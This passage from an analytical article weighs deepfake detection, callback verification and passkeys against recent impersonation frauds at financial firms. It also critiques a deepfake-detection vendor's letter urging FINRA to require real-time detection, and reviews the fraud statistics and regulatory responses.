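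His point that impersonation has become cheaper is better supported, since the campaign reached many firms. eSecurity Planet reports that Google's research and related data showed phishing sites aimed at more than 200 organizations in five weeks. Cheap labor and good software seem to explain that reach, without any voice cloning.

Colman was also right, based on public information, that none of the funds appeared to have lost data. But by later in August, more than two dozen organizations that the group had compromised since January had called in Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, according to CyberScoop. The law firm Goodwin writes in *Hackers Are Calling* (2026) that a major asset manager, which it does not name, confirmed in a state filing that it had been breached. The attackers took personal information, including Social Security numbers, over four days in July.

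Google traced about $10.7 million in ransom payments to the group between January and mid-May, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Larsen told the outlet that financial firms appeal to the group mainly because their deal data is so sensitive, and because criminals expect insured companies to pay.

The calls continued after the publicity. IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that voice phishing by a wider set of related groups sped up sharply around August. In September, healthcare overtook finance as the most frequent target. Attackers sometimes returned to the same organization weeks after failing.

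### Which defenses would have helped

Besides a detector, the other two candidates are independent verification, which confirms a request through a second channel such as a callback, and phishing-resistant login, which replaces codes and approval prompts with a passkey or hardware security key.

| Incident | Detector during the call | Independent verification | Phishing-resistant login |
|---|---|---|---|
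| Arup | Possibly, if it covered the meeting | Yes, before the first transfer | No, the employee made the payments |
| Ferrari | Possibly, if it covered the phone | Yes, though a personal question was enough | No |
| WPP | Possibly, if it covered the meeting | Yes, though staff saw through it anyway | No |
| Retool | Possibly, if the voice was a clone and the phone was covered | Yes | Yes, very probably |
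| Cryptocurrency scam | No, the voice came in recorded messages | Yes | No, not against the payment request |
| August 2026 calls | No, on the evidence of human callers and personal phones | Yes | Yes, if the firm allowed no weaker method |

Detection is most likely to work in the two video meetings, but it may not cover them. RealMeeting works in what Colman calls "approved" Teams meetings, and a meeting that criminals set up from their own account may not be approved. If the Arup footage was genuine and only the voices were fake, a detector would also have had to catch the fake audio, with the error rates that detectors show outside the laboratory.

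Colman's detection software would not have flagged the August calls. He concedes that it does not cover personal cellphones, and Larsen and colleagues write that the callers chose personal phones to get around companies' security tools. The voices were also human, so even if the software had monitored the calls, it would have raised no alarm if it worked properly.

Phishing-resistant login would have stopped these attacks at the fake page. A passkey holds a secret that works only on the web address where the employee registered it. On a lookalike address it produces nothing the attackers can use, and the employee has no code to type in or read out. GuidePoint Security writes that this makes the attackers' relay ineffective "regardless of how convincing the phishing page appears". A convincing voice would not make the relay work either. Google had recommended this remedy in May, and the callers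 usually claimed that the employee had to switch to a passkey.

Phishing-resistant login has gaps. GuidePoint Security found that the group targeted companies that already required a second login step but had not enforced the phishing-resistant kind everywhere. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers also used hijacked email accounts to reset passwords for applications outside the company's main login system. And a passkey can't stop an authorized employee who has been tricked into making a payment.

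Of the three, only independent verification could have helped in all six cases, because it doesn't depend on judging the voice. It requires the employee to choose the channel, whereas at Arup the criminals supplied it. In the August calls, a familiar number on the screen didn't prove who was calling, but an employee who hung up and dialed the help desk's published number would have reached the real help desk.

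The Ferrari executive's question worked because the answer came from a recent private conversation. A date of birth would have been a much worse test. The question was still not independent verification, because the executive asked it on the same call.

Colman's complaint about callbacks and code words has some merit. They slow down honest business and rely on an employee remembering the rule while someone senior or from IT insists the matter is urgent. The Retool employee was suspicious and still handed over the code. Without a way to check that a help-desk caller is genuine, a suspicious employee can only refuse or give in. Diallo recommends that companies establish such a check and make sure every employee knows it.

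Gartner advises firms to add checks to their riskiest processes or move those processes off the phone, which would lift some of this burden from the employee. The premise, as Colman summarizes it, is that the telephone alone is not a secure business channel. A firm should start by listing the processes that depend on spoken approval and ranking them by what an attacker could gain. Gartner also singles out the IT service desk, which is an easy target because its job is to help people who cannot log in.

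That last warning is about criminals who phone the help desk posing as employees, the reverse of the August calls. Goodwin similarly advises that checks before resetting someone's login should be as strict as those for a wire transfer. Gartner's remaining suggestion is to extend the tools that firms use against dishonest insiders to also catch honest employees acting on someone else's instructions. Such a tool should flag, for example, an employee who suddenly sends 15 payments to five accounts for a secret deal, whether or not anyone on the video call was real.

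## The request that regulators recognize real-time detection

Colman wants regulators to push firms toward detectors, although firms can adopt detectors, callbacks or passkeys without asking a regulator. He set out what he wants from financial regulators in a 2025 letter to FINRA, headed *FINRA Members Require Real-Time Deepfake Detection to Protect Investors*. His 2024 Senate testimony concerned deepfakes in elections.

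Colman was answering Regulatory Notice 25-07, in which FINRA (2025) asked how it should update its rules for modern workplaces. Most of the notice covered matters unrelated to deepfakes, such as branch offices, licensing exams and commissions for retired brokers, and only five questions concerned fraud. Colman answered two of those, on how technology had changed the fight against fraud and on what other tools would protect older investors. He also answered a question about keeping records of AI-generated communications.

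FINRA said it would propose any rule change separately. Proposing one requires authorization from its board and a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that oversees FINRA. Colman could at most hope to influence what FINRA proposed next.

### Permitting, protecting and requiring

Colman asks regulators to confirm that firms may use real-time detection, to shield firms that use it from some penalties, and to require firms to use it.

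Colman mainly asks FINRA to recognize real-time detection as a "reasonable and necessary component" of fraud prevention. Calling detection reasonable would let a firm cite it when FINRA asks what the firm did to prevent fraud, but calling it necessary would also let FINRA fault firms that don't have it.

Colman seems to want regulators to treat real-time detection as a requirement. In *Reality Defender answers FINRA call*, an interview with DCVC, a venture capital firm that has invested in his company, he said the rules should recognize detection as "not just reasonable, but necessary for compliance". Yet later in the letter he asks only that FINRA call it an "acceptable technology solution".

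| Where | What Colman asks for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 3110 (supervision) | Procedures for detecting AI-generated content when firms review communications | Requires detection in some form |
| Rule 2165 (financial exploitation) | Treating deepfake impersonation as exploitation, and closer checks on unusual requests from trusted contacts | Clarifies the rule and requires extra checks, though not a detector |
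| Rule 4512 (customer information) | Clear steps for authenticating clients and trusted contacts | Requires a procedure, though not a detector |
| Rule 3310 (money laundering) | "Reasonable technological measures" to detect synthetic media when verifying customers | Requires detection |
| Guidance | Recognition of detection as reasonable and of detector logs as valid records | Permits detection |
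| Safe harbor | Protection for firms that use detectors in good faith | Protects users |

Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise its staff, including by reviewing correspondence for signs of trouble. Colman argues that this supervision fails if supervisors cannot tell whether a client's message or call is genuine. He has a point, but firms often review correspondence afterwards, when a detector could help an investigation but not stop a payment. The review requirement covers written messages, including electronic ones, so applying it to phone calls would greatly expand it.

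Rule 2165 lets a firm temporarily hold a payment or trade when it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a vulnerable customer. The customer must be at least 65, or an adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The rule already covers attempted exploitation, and it applies whether the criminal used a cloned voice or a forged letter, so adding deepfakes to its text would change little.

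Colman also worries about criminals impersonating a trusted contact, the person a customer names for the firm to consult if something seems wrong. A trusted contact has no authority to move the customer's money, but an impostor could get a hold lifted by assuring the firm that a suspicious withdrawal was fine. The firm can largely avoid this by calling the trusted contact on the number it already has.

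The change to Rule 4512, which governs the customer information a firm keeps on file, would protect that number, which makes it the best idea in the letter. If a criminal can phone in as the customer and change the contact details, every later callback will reach the criminal. Strict authentication for such changes would make callbacks more reliable without favoring any vendor. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, later urged FINRA to clarify how firms should use and verify trusted contacts.

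Rule 3310 requires firms to have an anti-money-laundering program, which Colman connects with checking new customers' identities. For this rule, he explicitly asks for a technology requirement, which would probably apply more to identity documents, photographs and selfie videos than to phone calls.

#### The safe harbor

Under a safe harbor provision, a firm that meets certain conditions is not in breach of certain rules. Colman describes his proposal in one line and does not specify which rules it would cover or what would count as good faith.

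Regulatory recognition could protect a firm that delays a genuine customer's payment because of a false alarm. That would be sensible, since firms should not ignore alerts for fear of punishment. It could also protect a firm whose detector missed a cloned voice, which is riskier because a firm with a cheap, poor detector would get the same protection as a firm with a good one, and so have less reason to buy the good one. FINRA could reduce this problem by protecting only firms that test their detectors on their own calls and record the error rates.

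Colman says firms also need guidance because they are unsure what FINRA will accept. He names no firm that held off buying a detector for this reason, and some banks were already using detectors. His question about whether a detector's logs would satisfy FINRA's documentation requirements is more practical, since brokers must preserve many of their business communications and the answer isn't obvious.

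### The evidence in the letter

Colman opens with the $1.1 million fine that FINRA imposed on SoFi Securities in 2024. Criminals opened about 800 accounts at SoFi, used them to take $8.6 million from customers of other financial institutions, and withdrew about $2.5 million of it. In its order, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SoFi Securities Hit With $1.1M FINRA Fine Over Theft in Cash Accounts* (2024), FINRA blamed a largely automated approval process that was vulnerable to people using "fictitious or stolen identities". According to Finextra, SoFi also missed warning signs and had no written program for preventing identity theft.

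The SoFi fraud ran from December 2018 to April 2019, and neither account of the order mentions a deepfake or a phone call. Colman himself calls it "basic identity theft" in his post *Reality Defender Submits Comments to FINRA on Deepfakes*, then asks readers to imagine what deepfakes could do. The case isn't evidence for his concern about deepfakes, though the concern is reasonable.

A stronger argument would be that firms often respond to stolen identities by adding selfie and video checks, which criminals can then attack with deepfakes. Even so, the SoFi case shows that FINRA can already punish weak identity checks without a rule about deepfakes. It did so again in 2025, when it faulted two Robinhood companies for anti-money-laundering programs that failed to catch hackers taking over customers' accounts.

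Colman also writes, without giving a source for either figure, that one in five FINRA members has difficulty identifying customers and that 42% of fraud occurs when customers open accounts. He has better support when he quotes FINRA's 2025 oversight report, which warns that fraudsters use deepfakes to open brokerage accounts and to impersonate well-known finance personalities. But these impersonations usually reach investors through advertisements or social media, where a detector on a broker's phone line would not help.

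#### Deloitte's forecast

In the letter's only footnote, Colman cites a 2024 Deloitte forecast for the claim that AI-enabled fraud losses in the US financial sector could reach about $25 billion by 2027. Deloitte's headline figure was $40 billion, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Colman has used the larger figure elsewhere, both as losses by 2027 and as losses over three years. The second version is wrong because Deloitte was forecasting annual losses.

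Deloitte modeled conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for how widely criminals would adopt generative AI. Biometric Update reported the conservative figure as about $22 billion. Deloitte said fraud could cost "as much as" $40 billion, which suggests that this headline figure came from the aggressive scenario. Colman's $25 billion lies between the two and may come from the base scenario. If so, he chose a more cautious number than most people who cite this forecast.

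The bigger problem is that the forecast's starting figure, $12.3 billion, is close to the total that victims reported to the FBI in 2023 for *all* internet crime. Deloitte took the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks, scored each for its exposure to generative AI and projected its growth. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) gives the FBI's total for 2024 as $16.6 billion, a 33% increase, so the 2023 total was about $12.5 billion.

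The forecast appears to cover fraud in general, with AI making it grow faster. The 33% rise in 2024 was close to Deloitte's projection of 32% a year, but that doesn't mean AI caused the rise. Much of the $25 billion or $40 billion may not involve AI, let alone a cloned voice.

#### The FBI's count

The FBI counted AI-related losses separately for the first time in its report for 2025. They came to nearly $893 million across 22,364 complaints, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, or about 5% of the $17 billion in the headline. If the $25 billion refers to AI-related losses, the FBI's figure would have to grow 28-fold in two years to reach it.

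Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate or take over business accounts to obtain payments, accounted for just over $30 million. That was about 1% of the $3 billion that IC3, the FBI's complaint center, recorded for all such fraud. Calls in which scammers used a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble accounted for just over $5 million.

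The FBI acknowledged that its AI figures could be too low. They depend on victims mentioning AI, and someone fooled by a good clone may never find out it was fake. True losses could be several times higher and still fall far short of the forecasts.

The breakdown is a bigger problem for Colman than the total. In an investment scam, the victim usually believes in the investment and orders the transfer personally. A detector on the broker's phone line would correctly raise no alarm, because the caller would be the real customer speaking in their own voice.

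Many older investors also lose money this way. Older adults accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses that the FBI recorded, according to AARP, which represents older Americans. Deloitte separately forecasts that US losses from scams that trick victims into making payments themselves will rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, with investment scams accounting for most of the growth.

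### What regulators have done

FINRA's response to the comments fits these losses better than Colman's letter does. In January 2026, FINRA published three sets of proposals, none of which dealt with deepfake detection.

The first would encourage more customers to name a trusted contact, partly by letting firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact". The second would let firms hold suspicious payments from older or impaired customers for up to 145 business days instead of 55. The third, a new Rule 2166, would let a firm delay a payment or trade for a customer of any age if it reasonably believed that someone was defrauding them. FINRA calls this a "speed bump". The firm would have to notify the customer within two business days, and could use the delay to speak with the customer away from the scammer.

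FINRA first suggested a delay of up to five business days. The proposals it filed with the SEC on August 13 set the limit at ten, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). The US Senate has also unanimously passed a bill that would let mutual funds pause redemptions in cases of suspected elder fraud.

The industry's comments suggest how it might respond to a detection requirement. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, welcomed the speed bump as a safe harbor and not a duty. The head of the American Securities Association, another trade group, told FINRA that firms should be able to intervene without imposing "months-long freezes" or "intrusive data collection" on customers who had done nothing wrong. Software that analyzes every customer's voice could easily draw the same complaint about data collection.

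Rule 2166 would still meet a small part of Colman's request. A firm could treat a detector's alert as one reason to suspect fraud, and the rule would protect it from certain FINRA penalties if it then delayed the payment. But an alert alone might not justify a "reasonable belief". When clones are rare, most alerts are false, so a firm would want a second reason, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account.

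Colman had also asked for a way for firms to share information about deepfake attacks. FINRA's Financial Intelligence Fusion Center, which dates from March 2026, collects intelligence on fraud and cyber threats and sends it to firms through a secure portal. Other commenters had asked for more information sharing too, so there is little basis for crediting the center to his letter.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, came closer to endorsing detection. In an April 2025 speech on deepfakes, he urged banks to strengthen identity checks with AI tools, including facial recognition, voice analysis and behavioral biometrics. But the speech didn't bind banks, and Barr recommended a range of defenses.

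Colman overstates a November 2024 alert from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, when he says it mandates enhanced verification. The alert describes how criminals use deepfakes, especially in fake identity documents, and lists warning signs. It also suggests practices such as multi-factor authentication and live verification, and restates institutions' existing duty to report suspicious activity. It creates no new duty to verify customers more strictly or to scan live calls.

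### Objections to a requirement

Cost would be a serious problem for small firms. FINRA counted at least 1,135 members serving retail investors at the end of 2024. A small broker cannot spread the cost of a detector, and of the staff who handle its alerts, over millions of calls as a large bank can. Colman offers no price, cost estimate or exemption for small firms. FINRA, by contrast, published an economic assessment even for its optional delay, weighing the missed investments and annoyed customers it might cause.

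The best reply is that a small firm can be just as exposed as a large one, especially if its brokers rely on recognizing clients by voice. FINRA could also limit the duty to risky calls, such as requests to send money to a new account. But for a firm with few such calls, a callback would probably be cheaper than a detector and would also catch human impostors.

Colman has a clear commercial interest in this request. His letter includes a section on how Reality Defender's "proven" platform would help firms comply, and he asks FINRA to recognize real-time detection across voice, video and images, which is how he describes his own product. His interest doesn't make him wrong, and the technical standards he also asks FINRA to develop could let rival companies' detectors qualify. Still, FINRA would do better to specify the result it wants, such as confirming a caller's identity in a way that a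 perfect clone could not defeat, and let firms choose how to achieve it.

A requirement could also give firms false confidence. An employee who sees no alert may assume that the caller is genuine, even though detectors miss some clones and do not look for human impostors. Colman has since conceded much of this. These limits don't rule out a requirement, since regulators often require safeguards that sometimes fail.

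The danger comes from combining a requirement with a broad safe harbor. A firm could install a detector, stop calling customers back and still claim protection if a criminal got through. FINRA could avoid this by requiring a second channel for risky requests and treating detection as an optional extra. Colman's proposal for Rule 4512 would be a good place to start.
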